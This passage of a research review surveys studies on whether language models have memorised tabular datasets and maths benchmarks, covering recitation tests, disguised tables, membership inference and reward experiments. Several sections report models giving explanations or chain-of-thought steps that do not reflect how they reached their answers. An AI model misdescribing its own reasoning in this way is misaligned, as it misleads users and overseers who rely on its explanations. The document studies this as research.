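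In the revised paper, this happened on Adult and Titanic for all six models, on Credit for five and on Iris for four. The framework detected nothing on a synthetic table made for the study or on four other public tables, which cover blood donors, diabetes patients, mushrooms and telescope readings. Chance can't explain this pattern, because a threshold of 0.01 would produce only about one false alarm across six models, nine tables and two kinds of question.

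The accuracy of Qwen-32B on the completion questions shows how the four versions differ. Random guessing would give 0.20.

| Dataset | Real | Like | Swapped | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Titanic | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Credit | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Iris | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The first version of the paper reported very similar figures for Qwen-32B on Adult: 0.73 for the real table, 0.57 for the like version and 0.13 for the obfuscated one. So the model did fairly well on the like version just from knowing which values are common, better on the real table, where the columns fitted together, and no better than chance on the obfuscated one, where the words had lost their meaning.

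The exception is Credit, where accuracy on the obfuscated table still reached 0.69 in the first version of the paper. A likely reason is that the table records each client's credit card bills for six successive months, so a model can estimate a missing bill from the neighbouring months, whatever the columns are called. The revised results fit this explanation. When the researchers hid half of the columns, which would often remove the neighbouring months too, Qwen-32B's accuracy on the real Credit table fell from 0.81 to 0.28. Its high score on Credit may therefore depend heavily on information in the question.

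### How far common sense would get

The framework's main weakness is that a model could beat random guessing on a table it has never seen. One of the paper's sample questions, from Adult, describes a man with a professional degree who works 67 hours a week and earns more than 50,000 dollars. His age, occupation and capital loss are missing. The options are a 39-year-old in a professional job, an 82-year-old clerk, and farm or fishing workers aged 37, 62 and 84. Most people would choose the 39-year-old professional without having heard of Adult.

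The synthetic table doesn't address this problem, because common sense is useless on computer-generated columns with no real-world meaning. The right control would be a realistic table, with columns such as age and education, that no model could have seen. The public tables on which the framework found nothing are some reassurance. The diabetes table includes age, number of pregnancies and body mass index, and common sense wasn't enough to beat random guessing on it. But those columns probably offer less to reason from than education and occupation.

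Choosing unusual rows helps a little, because common sense works best on typical people. The two stronger baselines help more, because a model can't beat them using only how common each value is. Four of the six models beat at least one of these baselines on Titanic, most did on Iris, and only Qwen-32B did on Credit. None did on Adult, with either kind of question. The evidence of contamination on Adult is therefore weaker than the unanimous result suggests, since it rests entirely on the models beating random guesses.

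Even on Titanic, common sense could explain why a model beats the stronger baselines. They treat each column separately, so a model can beat them by using relationships between columns, such as first-class tickets costing more or people with the title "Master" being boys. These relationships could come from world knowledge or from familiarity with the dataset.

Like anonymised feature names, the altered versions of the tables can't separate world knowledge from familiarity with the dataset. Turning "professional school" into "c14" removes both, so the fall from 0.71 to 0.12 shows that the model was using meanings but doesn't show where it had learned them. Swapping the values makes both kinds of knowledge misleading.

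The obfuscated version does provide some evidence about memorised rows, because it keeps the numbers, including Adult's census weights, which are often unique to one person. A model that had memorised the file might recognise a row by its weight and fill in the rest. On Adult, none of the six models scored above 0.25 on these completion questions, which is consistent with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failing to recite Adult's rows.

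Silvestri and colleagues stress that their framework can show contamination but cannot rule it out. For example, Llama 3 70B passed Bordt and colleagues' header test on Diabetes by continuing the opening rows of the file, but the multiple-choice questions detected no contamination on that dataset for a Llama model of the same size.

They also suggest that recitation is the least sensitive kind of test and completion the most sensitive. This seems right, since completion questions require less specific knowledge and are therefore easier. But for the same reason, a model can answer more of them by common sense.

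### Recognising individual rows

The two versions of the paper report different results for the existence questions. The first reports no sign that models could recognise individual rows, but the revision reports that larger models could, including on Adult and Titanic.

The revised results for the like version cast doubt on this. Its rows are made by combining randomly drawn values, so almost none of them describe a real person or flower, and a model can hardly have seen them in training. Nevertheless, the models picked out the "existing" row about as often as they did with real rows on most of the tables:

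| Dataset and model | Real rows | Invented rows |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, Qwen-14B | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Adult, Llama-70B | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Titanic, Qwen-14B | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Titanic, Llama-70B | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Credit, Qwen-14B | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Iris, Qwen-14B | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Iris, Llama-70B | 0.36 | 0.20 |

These models must be using something other than memory to answer correctly about invented rows. For example, the wrong options may contain less typical values. The same clue would also help with real rows. These models did clearly better with real rows only on Iris, which is also the table that models most often recite.

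A model could also answer one sample existence question correctly without recognising the row. The question's five options describe an 81-year-old widow with a bachelor's degree, and differ in her type of employer, her census weight and a number that encodes her education. Only one option has 13, Adult's code for a bachelor's degree, so a model that knows the code can eliminate the other four. Its success would reflect real familiarity with Adult's coding scheme, but not with the widow's row.

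### A survey of fifteen models

*Detection of Large Language Model Contamination with Tabular Data* (Ronval, Dupont and Nijssen, 2025) tested more models, using nine tests that a program can score. Three test knowledge about a dataset, for example by asking the model to list its columns or to name the dataset from a list of columns. The other six test knowledge of the dataset's contents and include several kinds of completion.

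For answers in words, their program checks the expected answer against an English dictionary. If the expected answer contains words that are not in the dictionary, such as Adult's column name "fnlwgt", the program counts any reply that includes at least one of them as a sign of contamination. If the expected answer contains only dictionary words, the reply must include all of them. The first rule is sensible, since a model is unlikely to write "fnlwgt" by accident. The second is riskier, because a model asked to list the possible values of a column for sex could pass by writing "male" and "female" without knowing the dataset.

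The researchers included a thyroid cancer dataset released after every model's training cutoff, and no model passed the knowledge tests on it, which suggests that the tests rarely give false positives. The overall contamination scores, which run from 0 to 1, were 0.53 to 0.60 for the five closed GPT and Gemini models and 0.22 to 0.51 for eight models with downloadable weights. Two models with public training data, GPT-J and T0, scored 0.17 and 0.01 respectively.

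Ronval and colleagues conclude that larger and more closed models are more likely to be contaminated. Their results are consistent with this, but larger models are also better at following instructions, so they may simply be better at showing what they know. Similarly, a lower score from a newer model doesn't necessarily mean that it knows less. Gemini 1.5 scored slightly lower than Gemini 1.0, partly because it often replied that it lacked the information to answer, and Gemma 2 lost points because it wrote code instead of naming the dataset.

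In a separate test, the models classified rows as either genuine or altered by swapping one value with another row's. Half of the 100 rows for each dataset were genuine, so guessing would give 0.50. Gemini 1.5 averaged 0.70 and the three GPT models about 0.60, while most open models were near 0.50. Gemini 1.0, which had the highest contamination score, scored only 0.51. Common sense could again explain some of the success, because a swap can create an odd combination, such as a woman whose relationship is "husband".

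### Creating or finding known exposure

All of these tests must infer exposure from a model's answers. Ronval and colleagues write that the best way to check their approach would be to train models with and without contamination, but they lacked the hardware. Experimenters can use less computing power by fine-tuning an existing model (training it further) on rows they choose. They can then compare its answers on those rows with its answers on similar rows it has not seen.

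Capano and Böhler (2026), in *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, tested for memorization with a method called ICLMEM. Their model, ConTextTab, is trained specifically to predict missing values in tables and learns each new task from example rows that the user supplies. They removed duplicate rows and split each dataset into two groups with similar labels, one for fine-tuning and one to hold back. They also scrambled labels so that the model had to learn pairings that general knowledge would not predict.

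One test for memory uses prompt examples that contain no useful information. If the possible labels are yes and no, the examples include the row in question twice, once labelled yes and once labelled no. Nothing in the examples favours either answer, so a preference for the right one has to come from training. The test averages the model's loss over 48 variations of the examples. The loss is low when the model gives the right label a high probability.

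Some rows are easy to label even for a model that has never seen them. The researchers therefore subtract the score of the same model before fine-tuning:

$$\Delta S(q)=S_{\text{tuned}}(q)-S_{\text{base}}(q)$$

Here $q$ is the row and $S$ is the average loss. This comparison largely answers the objection about common sense, because both versions of the model start with the same general knowledge. If fine-tuning lowers the loss more for rows the model saw than for rows it didn't, the likely cause is memory of those rows. Silvestri and colleagues' framework has no such reference model, and they propose controlled exposure as future work.

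Even when models were known to have seen the data, the signal was modest. The researchers found it on 8 of 10 datasets, where the scores separated seen rows from unseen ones with an AUC of at most 0.67 (chance would give 0.5). They detected it most often when each training step used only 50 rows, in 12% of those runs, compared with 1.8% of runs with 512 rows per step. Under more realistic conditions, with several datasets and changing examples, the number of datasets with a detectable signal fell from five to one.

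*Tab-MIA*, a 2026 benchmark, got much stronger results with LLMs. Models fine-tuned on tables for as few as three passes through the data were vulnerable to membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. The AUC was close to 0.9 in most cases. Results varied with how the tables were written out as text.

The two studies differ in their models, data and methods, so we can't say which difference matters most. Fine-tuning concentrates a model's training on a few tables just before the test. In ordinary training, a table is a tiny part of the text, and the trace it leaves may be much weaker unless it appears many times. A model may therefore have seen a table even if a test fails to detect it.

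When the training data are public, researchers can search them for test rows. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, did this for Tabula-8B, a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training on about 4 million tables. They checked the datasets on which it scored highest. One dataset, on women's participation in the US labour force, appeared word for word in the training data, and Tabula-8B's accuracy on it was 99.6%.

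Other overlaps were harder to find because removing exact duplicates misses records that appear in several tables with slightly different column names. A model may also learn an association that solves the task, such as which weekday goes with which date, without seeing the test rows.

A search like this doesn't depend on how well a model responds to a prompt, but it shows only that the model was exposed to a dataset, not whether the exposure affected its performance. For comparison, Gorla and Puduppully took the Llama model that Tabula-8B is built on and fine-tuned it on general instructions that contained no tables. It recovered 92.2% of Tabula-8B's performance on ordinary classification tasks, which suggests that training on tables contributed little to those results. But Tabula-8B was barely better on those tasks than always predicting the most common class, so there was little performance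 to explain. The comparison model may also have seen some of the datasets in Llama 3's original training data, which are not public.

### Current models

Few published tests cover the latest models. The most relevant results come from *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, November 2026), which examines how well LLMs design predictive models. The newest models in the study are Anthropic's Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and the Astra and Sol versions of OpenAI's GPT-6. Zhang and Coston gave the LLMs a description of a table and ten sample rows, and asked them to write code to predict an outcome.

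Two of the tables came from well-known publications. One is a synthetic version of the hospital data behind a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues, which found racial bias in an algorithm that used healthcare costs to measure patients' needs. The other, called JOBS, comes from an American job-training programme that economists have analysed for decades. The researchers disguised both tables by renaming the columns, removing some of them and slightly altering the numbers. They also set the hospital data in a fictional Australian health network.

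They then searched the responses for the names of the original datasets, papers and authors. The names appeared in 276 of 1,050 responses about the hospital data (26.3%) and in 17 of 1,050 about JOBS (1.6%). Zhang and Coston caution that some of these responses may refer only to related research. This is a serious possibility for the hospital data, because a prompt about using costs to choose patients for extra care would remind many researchers of the Obermeyer study, whatever data came with it.

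A search for names can also miss familiarity with a dataset. In an earlier check, the researchers read older models' responses in full. None of GPT-5.6 Sol's 30 responses named the source of the hospital data, but four repeated the study's central point that costs reflect unequal access to care. The model could have learned this point from the study or from the many discussions of it, without knowing the table.

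How often models named a source was also a poor guide to how well they did the task. The correct approach was to predict what would happen without an intervention, such as job training, even though some people in the data had received it. When the prompt gave no hint of this approach, the newer models wrote suitable code in 78% of responses about JOBS, whose source the models hardly ever named, and in only 2% of responses about the hospital data. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did best on JOBS because they had learned from the large literature that analyses it.

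## Comparisons of seen with unseen data, and of data in disguise

A model that can recite a table may not use that knowledge when it makes a prediction. To find out whether it does, some researchers compare its performance on tables from before its training cutoff, which it may have seen, with its performance on later tables. Others disguise a familiar table, changing how it looks but not the underlying problem, and check whether accuracy falls.

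### Four versions of each table

Bordt and colleagues combined the two designs in 2024, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each prompt contained 20 solved cases, written as lists of feature names and values, and then a case to predict. The researchers presented every table in four versions:

- The original version keeps the values exactly as they stand in the public file, and the prompt names the dataset.
- The perturbed version changes individual digits that don't matter for the prediction, and garbles names and ID numbers. The prompt still names the dataset.
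- The reworded version gives columns and categories new names with the same meaning, so "BMI" becomes "Body mass index", and rounds the numbers. The prompt describes the task but doesn't name the dataset.
- The statistical version calls the columns X1, X2 and so on, replaces categories with codes, and rescales the numbers so that every column has the same average and spread.

Someone who knew how to predict survival from a passenger's age, sex and ticket class would do about equally well on the first three versions. A model that had memorised the file might do worse on the second and third, because they no longer contain the exact text it had learned. The fourth version also removes most of the information a model would need to apply world knowledge.

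The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on the five familiar tables and on four of the five new ones.

| Dataset | Original | Perturbed | Reworded | Statistical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic (familiar) | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Adult (familiar) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Diabetes (familiar) | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Wine (familiar) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Iris (familiar) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
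| Census income, 2022 (new) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Intensive care (new) | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| FICO credit (new) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Census travel, 2022 (new) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

Average accuracy on the familiar tables fell from 0.89 in the original version to 0.83 in the reworded one, but it did not fall on the new tables. Bordt and colleagues conclude that memorisation inflates estimates of how well LLMs learn from examples. GPT-4 beat a trained logistic regression by 17 points on the original Titanic data, but by only one point after rewording.

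Half of the 6-point average loss came from Titanic alone. On the other datasets, the average loss was 4 points. Most of Titanic's loss appeared as soon as the researchers garbled the passengers' names and ID numbers, so GPT-4 was apparently recalling what had happened to particular people. It may have learned some of this outside the dataset, since lists of the survivors are easy to find.

Rewording lowered the score by only 2 points on Adult and by one point on the new census income table, which its creators designed to resemble Adult. There is therefore little sign that GPT-4 used memorised rows to make predictions on Adult, which fits its failure to recite rows from the middle of that file. But rewording leaves the relationships between columns unchanged, so a model that had learned from Adult how marriage relates to income could apply that pattern just as well under a new column name.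 Although the experiment is a good test of whether a model recalls rows, it can't reliably show whether the model uses familiar patterns, which probably matter more for feature attributions.

The familiar and new tables differ in more than familiarity. Comparing versions of the same table largely solves this problem, because each table serves as its own control. The GPT-4 version in this experiment also had training data up to December 2023, which could have included some of the "new" tables, although the model showed no sign of having memorised them.

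In a separate test, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 20 days of prices and asked them to predict the next day's, changing only the year. For the NASDAQ stock index, GPT-4's average error was 0.07% in 2020, before its training cutoff, and 1.30% in 2022, after it. Repeating the previous day's price would have given an error of 1.20% in 2022. GPT-4's low error in 2020 was almost certainly due to memory of the prices.

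### What the examples alone can teach

The last step, from the reworded to the statistical version, lowered GPT-4's average on the four new tables from 0.70 to 0.55. Bordt and colleagues take this as evidence that much of its performance on new tables comes from world knowledge. The fifth new table, Spaceship Titanic, supports this interpretation. It describes a fictional event in made-up terms, so world knowledge is of little help, and the last step did not cause the same drop there. But the statistical version removes names, categories and natural units together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them GPT-4 relied on.

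To measure what the models could learn from examples alone, the researchers created artificial problems. Each case was a list $x$ of random numbers, with the label

$$y=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x^\top z\ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $z$ is a hidden list of random weights. With two features and 20 examples, both models did about as well as logistic regression. As the number of features grew, they fell behind quickly. With eight features, GPT-4 needed 200 examples to match a method that simply copies the label of the most similar example, and it still did worse than logistic regression. GPT-3.5 hardly benefited from extra examples.

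Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model released in February 2026, has a similar weakness. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki tested it on tables whose columns they had combined at random into a chosen number of new ones, which roughly preserves the information. Eight conventional methods held steady or improved as the number of columns grew, while Claude got worse. By about 16 columns, it did no better on most datasets than always choosing the most common class.

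Claude had to answer directly from the prompt, without tools, so the result doesn't apply to models that can write and run code. The mixed columns also had no meaning. Still, the result suggests that if a model learns little from examples with 14 columns, as in Adult, its good predictions on such a table probably come mostly from knowledge gained in training.

### Tables from before and after the cutoff

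Simple comparisons of old and new tables are harder to interpret. Sanatizadeh, Fatemi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, tested a system of GPT-4o agents that analyse features, retrieve similar cases and make a prediction. They compared it with AutoML tools, which automatically train and combine many conventional models. The agents often did better than these tools on five well-known tables, including Adult and Titanic. The best AutoML tool beat the agents by 0.02 to 0.19 in AUC on five of six newer tables, and no method did much better than chance on the sixth.

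The researchers attribute the agents' success on the old tables to memorisation. Another possible explanation is that common sense is less useful on the newer tables. There, the AutoML tools could learn the pattern from the whole training set, whereas the agents' prompts contained at most ten examples. Two of the six "new" tables may not be new. The paper describes all six as released after September 2024, but its references date the tables on student depression and postpartum depression to 2023. The agents' largest deficit was on the postpartum table, so if GPT-4o had seen that table, the exposure didn't help it much.

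A better design includes a predictor that can't have memorised the old tables. In *Do You Even Need More Data?*, Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026) used TabPFN-3 Plus, from a family of models that learn from large numbers of synthetic tables. Their benchmark, TabLens, includes 24 classic tables and 8 published after October 2024. GPT-4o-mini, with no solved examples, averaged an AUC of 0.731 on the classic tables and 0.664 on the new ones. TabPFN, with 16 examples, averaged 0.736 and 0.693. Since TabPFN also did worse on the new tables, they are probably harder, which Grushina and colleagues consider a better explanation than memorisation.

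GPT-4o-mini's drop was slightly larger than TabPFN's, but eight tables are too few to draw much from the difference. The paper's text also gives a different drop for TabPFN, from 0.772 to 0.695, which would make TabPFN's drop the larger one. The safest conclusion is that any advantage from familiarity was small compared with the differences in difficulty.

An AUC below 0.5 means that a model tends to rank cases in the wrong order. Grushina and colleagues replaced every such score with 1 minus the score, so their comparison could hide mistakes caused by misplaced familiarity. For example, if an LLM assumes that a new table follows a familiar pattern when it actually follows the opposite one, its AUC might be 0.3 but would be recorded as 0.7.

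The researchers also checked whether models could recognise each classic table and reconstruct its cells. They flagged only 2 of the 24 tables as likely leaks. As with the recitation tests, a model that fails to reconstruct a table's cells may still be familiar with its patterns.

Gorla and Puduppully compared Tabula-8B with a control built from the same Llama model but trained on general instructions instead of tables. For tasks that ask which quarter of a range a number falls into, they also gave the control 10,000 practice examples in that format. The table shows how many percentage points each model scored above always choosing the most common answer.

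| Tasks | Tabula-8B | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| 12 on stocks and other financial data | 66.1 | 48.2 |
| 14 on other subjects | 6.5 | 6.7 |

Training on tables therefore helped only on the financial data. The researchers found individual Bitcoin test records in up to four separate parts of Tabula-8B's training data, including the closing price that the model was supposed to predict. Because the two models share a starting point, comparing them gives stronger evidence that exposure affects performance than comparing old and new tables does.

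The evidence still isn't conclusive. The researchers searched for leaks only among the tasks with the highest scores, then treated all financial tables as likely to be contaminated. Training on tables might also help with financial data in legitimate ways. Some of these tasks also have a shortcut, since the "adjusted" closing price in the prompt is often almost the same as the closing price. The comparison model could also use that shortcut, which may be why it did so well on these tasks.

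More direct evidence comes from a task in which a model has to name a Pokémon's type. Tabula-8B was right 99% of the time. Another version of the comparison model, without the practice examples, got 98 cases wrong, and all 98 appeared in Tabula-8B's training data with their correct answers.

### Fame and exact values

If familiarity with datasets strongly affected accuracy, LLMs should do best on the most famous ones. Ding (2026), in *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model*, tested this with two small models, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini, on 18 public business datasets. In a university course, 126 students each evaluated three of the datasets, so 16 to 29 students independently ran each test.

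Ding scored each dataset's fame from 1 to 5, based on how widely it appears in tutorials and repositories. The rank correlation between fame and the models' lowest error without examples was −0.13, so error tended to be very slightly lower on more famous datasets. A correlation this weak could easily arise by chance.

The result is weaker than it sounds. With 18 datasets, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. All 18 are also standard datasets that the models had almost certainly seen, so the study compares well-known datasets with very well-known ones. Ding calls the fame score a weak instrument and therefore also ran an experiment.

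Ding changed one part of the prompt at a time for three of the more famous datasets and three of the less famous. Hiding the feature names or what the task was about had weak and inconsistent effects. Replacing exact numbers with labelled deciles, from 0 for the lowest tenth of values in a column to 9 for the highest, had a large effect. The LLM's performance fell towards chance on the datasets where it had previously beaten chance.

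To test whether the result arose because deciles discard too much information, Ding trained a logistic regression on the same deciles. Its AUC fell by at most 0.09, so the deciles still contained most of what a predictor needs. The LLM, unlike the logistic regression, depended on the exact numbers.

World knowledge about ordinary units would produce this dependence even without any memory of the dataset. A doctor knows that a blood glucose of 190 is high, but "decile 9" only means that it is high for this group of patients. The logistic regression can learn from labelled cases what decile 9 implies, while an LLM with few or no examples has to guess.

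The scoring may also exaggerate the drop, because Ding calculated the AUC from the LLM's yes-or-no answers alone. If the deciles raised the LLM's threshold for answering "yes" so far that it answered "no" for everybody, its AUC would be exactly 0.5, even if it could still distinguish the people at greater risk.

Deciles hurt the LLM by 0.25 more on the famous datasets than on the obscure ones. This could be a sign of memorisation, but it could also arise because the LLM had more accuracy to lose on the famous datasets. Suppose its AUC is 0.80 on a famous dataset and 0.55 on an obscure one, and deciles reduce both to 0.50. The losses are then 0.30 and 0.05, which differ by 0.25 without any memorisation. Ding makes this point and does not claim to have shown memorisation.

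### The left-out class

Garnelo and Czarnecki's memorisation test does not require comparable tables. The prompt leaves out a class, and the model has to label the rows that belong to it. Claude Opus 4.6 had near-perfect results on Iris and breast cancer, and it also recovered many of the missing labels for tables about wines and banknotes.

Knowing the class names can't explain this. The paper's appendix shows that the columns and classes had numbers instead of names, and the prompt did not name the dataset.

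But the label numbers could reveal the missing class. The standard prompt in the appendix specifies that labels are whole numbers starting from 0 and mentions both class 0 and class 1. If all the labelled rows belong to class 1 and the new rows look quite different, Claude could infer that the new rows belong to class 0 without having seen the dataset. In Iris, if the prompt shows classes 0 and 2, the missing class must be 1. The eight conventional methods' scores of zero don't rule out this kind of inference by Claude, because those methods can only predict labels that appear in their training rows.

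For breast cancer, memory is still the more likely explanation. That table has 30 columns, and the same paper shows that Claude learns poorly from examples in wide tables, so it would probably struggle to notice that the new rows looked different. This inference is much easier with the Iris and banknote tables, which have only four columns. A good control would be a freshly generated table with few columns and equally distinct classes. The researchers included a synthetic table with a simple dividing line between its classes, and the test did not flag it, but that table had 32 columns and the classes lay right next to each other.

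### Why studies disagree about feature names

Ding found that hiding feature names made little difference, but other studies found large effects. *From Prompts to Trees* reports that hiding feature and class names on six newer datasets lowered accuracy in 22 of 24 comparisons, by 20 percentage points on average. The effect was small in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026), where Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used tools to build a simple predictive model from 250 labelled rows. Replacing all the names with codes raised the error by 1.1 points on average over eight datasets, and lowered it on two of them.

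| Study | What the researchers hid | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| *From Prompts to Trees* | Feature and class names | 20 points of accuracy |
| Bordt and colleagues, GPT-4 on four new tables | Feature names, categories and units | About 15 points of accuracy |
| Grushina and colleagues, no examples | Feature names and task description | 0.08 to 0.14 in AUC |
| Grushina and colleagues, 64 examples | Feature names and task description | 0.01 to 0.03 in AUC |
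| *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* | Dataset, feature, category and class names | 1.1 points of error |
| Ding | Feature names only | Weak and inconsistent |

The figures for Grushina and colleagues are for the four larger of their five models.

Model size might explain some of the disagreement. In the TabLens experiments, adding a task description to the feature names raised the AUC of the four larger models by 0.03 to 0.06 but slightly lowered that of the smallest, which has 1.7 billion parameters. Small models may benefit less from meaningful words. However, GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, gained about 0.10 from names and description together, so size alone can't explain Ding's weak effects.

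The type of task doesn't explain much either. In the experiment with anonymised names described earlier, Memar and colleagues found that names helped far more in regression than in classification. But the largest and smallest effects in the table above all come from classification.

A better explanation is that names matter less when the prompt contains more labelled rows. Grushina and colleagues tested this directly, using the same models and tables throughout. Hiding the names and description lowered GPT-4o-mini's AUC by 0.103 when the prompt had no labelled rows, but by only 0.032 when it had 64. The other models followed the same pattern. This would also explain the small effect in the Gemini study, where the model had 250 rows and software to analyse them.

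It doesn't explain Ding's result, since the standard prompts in that study had at most five examples. The LLM had beaten chance only on the more famous datasets, so hiding the names could hardly lower its performance on the other three. The prompts also kept a description of the target, which could partly make up for missing feature names. Ma and colleagues measured this effect with five examples. Feature names raised R-squared by about 0.24 when the prompt did not name the target, and by 0.20 when it did. A named target therefore replaces only a small part of what feature names provide. Ding's interpretation also varies, since the paper's abstract says the LLM depends on recognisable feature names.

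The choice of measure also matters, especially when researchers hide the class names. A model might separate two groups of patients well but have to guess which one is "Class 1". If it guesses wrong, an accuracy of 80% becomes 20%. The TabLens scoring rule would not penalize this mistake, because it reverses any AUC below 0.5. Part of the 20-point loss in *From Prompts to Trees* may come from swapped labels, even if the model interpreted the features correctly.

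Finally, the result depends on what replaces the feature names. An earlier test of TabLLM, a language model adapted to tables, removed the names together with the sentence template around them, so a drop in performance could have come from the change of format. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) examines that test, but keeps the template and replaces the names with neutral labels such as "feature_001".

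### From accuracy to attributions

Almost all of these studies measure accuracy, so they provide only indirect evidence about attributions. If a disguise leaves the problem intact but lowers accuracy, at least some of the original predictions depended on whatever the disguise removed. For GPT-4 on Titanic, this was mostly the passengers' names and ID numbers. A faithful attribution for those predictions would rank the name highly. If GPT-4 had cited sex and ticket class instead, it would have misdescribed how it made its predictions, even though those features are a good explanation of who survived the disaster. Bordt and colleagues did not ask for reasons, so we don't know which features it would have cited.

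Recall can also affect attributions, because any value that helps a model recognise a row can receive a high SHAP score, even if it has nothing to do with the outcome. An unusual census weight in Adult could be such a value. A high score for a column like this would suggest memorisation, but a low score would be weaker evidence against it, because the other values may be enough to identify the row when that one is missing.

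A model can stay accurate on disguised data even if its stated attributions don't come from the case. Rewording the Adult dataset lowered GPT-4's accuracy by only 2 points, so its predictions did not depend much on exact rows. But when asked for its reasons, it could still have repeated a list of important features from a tutorial. The prediction and the explanation are separate outputs and may draw on different sources, as they seemed to do in Dasula and colleagues' study of kidney patients. Average accuracy can also stay the same while the model's answers for many people change, along with the features that drive those answers.

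Only Garnelo and Czarnecki asked for explanations as well as predictions, and they used new data. They generated 20 problems in which each case was a point on a plane and the classes formed shapes such as rings, spirals or a checkerboard. Claude received 160 labelled points, predicted the classes of 40 more, and described the rule it had used in words and as a formula. They plotted the formula and compared it with the true pattern.

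| Predictions | Explanation | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the true pattern | Matched | 6 |
| Matched the true pattern | Did not match | 4 |
| Did not match | Did not match | 10 |

The explanation failed to match the data in 14 of the 20 problems. It may still have been faithful in ten of these, because the predictions were wrong too and a wrong explanation can accurately describe wrong predictions. The clearest evidence of unfaithfulness comes from the other four, where the predictions were good but the explanation was bad. Measuring faithfulness in the remaining problems would require checking how often the formula gives the same answers as Claude. The paper doesn't report this, although the researchers had both the formulas and the predictions.

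Familiarity with a dataset can't explain the four clear mismatches, because the points were new and had no meaningful names. In a separate experiment on the same 20 patterns, Claude's predictions agreed 91% of the time with a method that copies the label of the nearest example, which suggests another cause. If Claude predicts in roughly this way, its decisions depend on which labelled points are nearby, and a short formula may not be able to describe them.

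## Recalled answers and written reasoning on text benchmarks

On mathematics and other text benchmarks, the input features are the words and numbers of a problem, and the explanation is usually the reasoning a model writes before its answer (its chain of thought). Many of these problems and their solutions have been online for years, so a model may recall an answer from its training data and still write out steps that lead to it.

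Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, use a school problem as an example. If a stack of six books is 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, the average book has 12 × 80 ÷ 6 = 160 pages. A model that remembers the number 160 can write the same calculation as a model that works it out. Their answers differ only if the problem changes. At 90 pages to the inch, the calculated answer becomes 180, but the remembered answer is still 160. The 80 in the original question had no effect on the remembered answer, although the model's written steps multiply by it.

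*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) calls this post-hoc reasoning, in which a model constructs steps to justify a predetermined answer. The steps occasionally contain signs of it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of a model that calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and later uses 13 without comment. The written calculation can't have produced the 13, but the model didn't necessarily remember the answer. It may have calculated the side correctly without writing that down. When every step is correct, the steps don't show whether the answer came first.

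### Completing a problem from its opening words

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked whether models had already seen benchmark problems by giving them the start of each problem and letting them continue. They tested the Qwen2.5 family of open models, with Llama 3.1 8B for comparison. The table shows how often each model exactly reproduced the rest of a problem after seeing the first 60%.

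| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Given only 40% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 39.2% of the problems. In one case, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was given only enough text to show that the question was about how many integers above 1 have some property. It filled in the property (that 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power), wrote a coherent solution and gave the correct answer, 7. Like the row completion tests for tables, these completions are very strong evidence of exposure to the benchmark.

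A model's ability to complete benchmark questions is weaker evidence that it remembered the answers, because once it has written out the missing part of a question, it can solve it in the ordinary way. When given 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of MATH-500 correctly, almost the same as the percentage of problems it completed. The two figures were also within about two percentage points of each other when the model was given 40% or 80% of each problem. The model could have recalled the questions and answers together, or recalled the questions and then worked out the answers.

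### Rewards that ignore the right answer

Wu and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to improve a model's mathematics in which a program rewards the model for each correct final answer. Earlier researchers had found that Qwen models improved even when the rewards were random, and Wu and colleagues confirmed this on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores rose when a coin toss decided the rewards, and also when the model got rewards for matching a common wrong answer, while Llama gained little or got worse.

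The training may have helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers, or Qwen may be good enough at mathematics to benefit from poor feedback. To test the second explanation, the researchers generated new arithmetic problems of 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained the model on 700 problems and tested it on 300, separately for 5-step and 10-step problems. With correct rewards, it improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards brought no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards quickly ruined its performance.

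So strong mathematical ability alone does not make random rewards useful on every kind of problem. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500. This is plausible, but besides being new to the model, the control problems are pure arithmetic, their answers have long decimals, and the reward gives partial credit for near misses.

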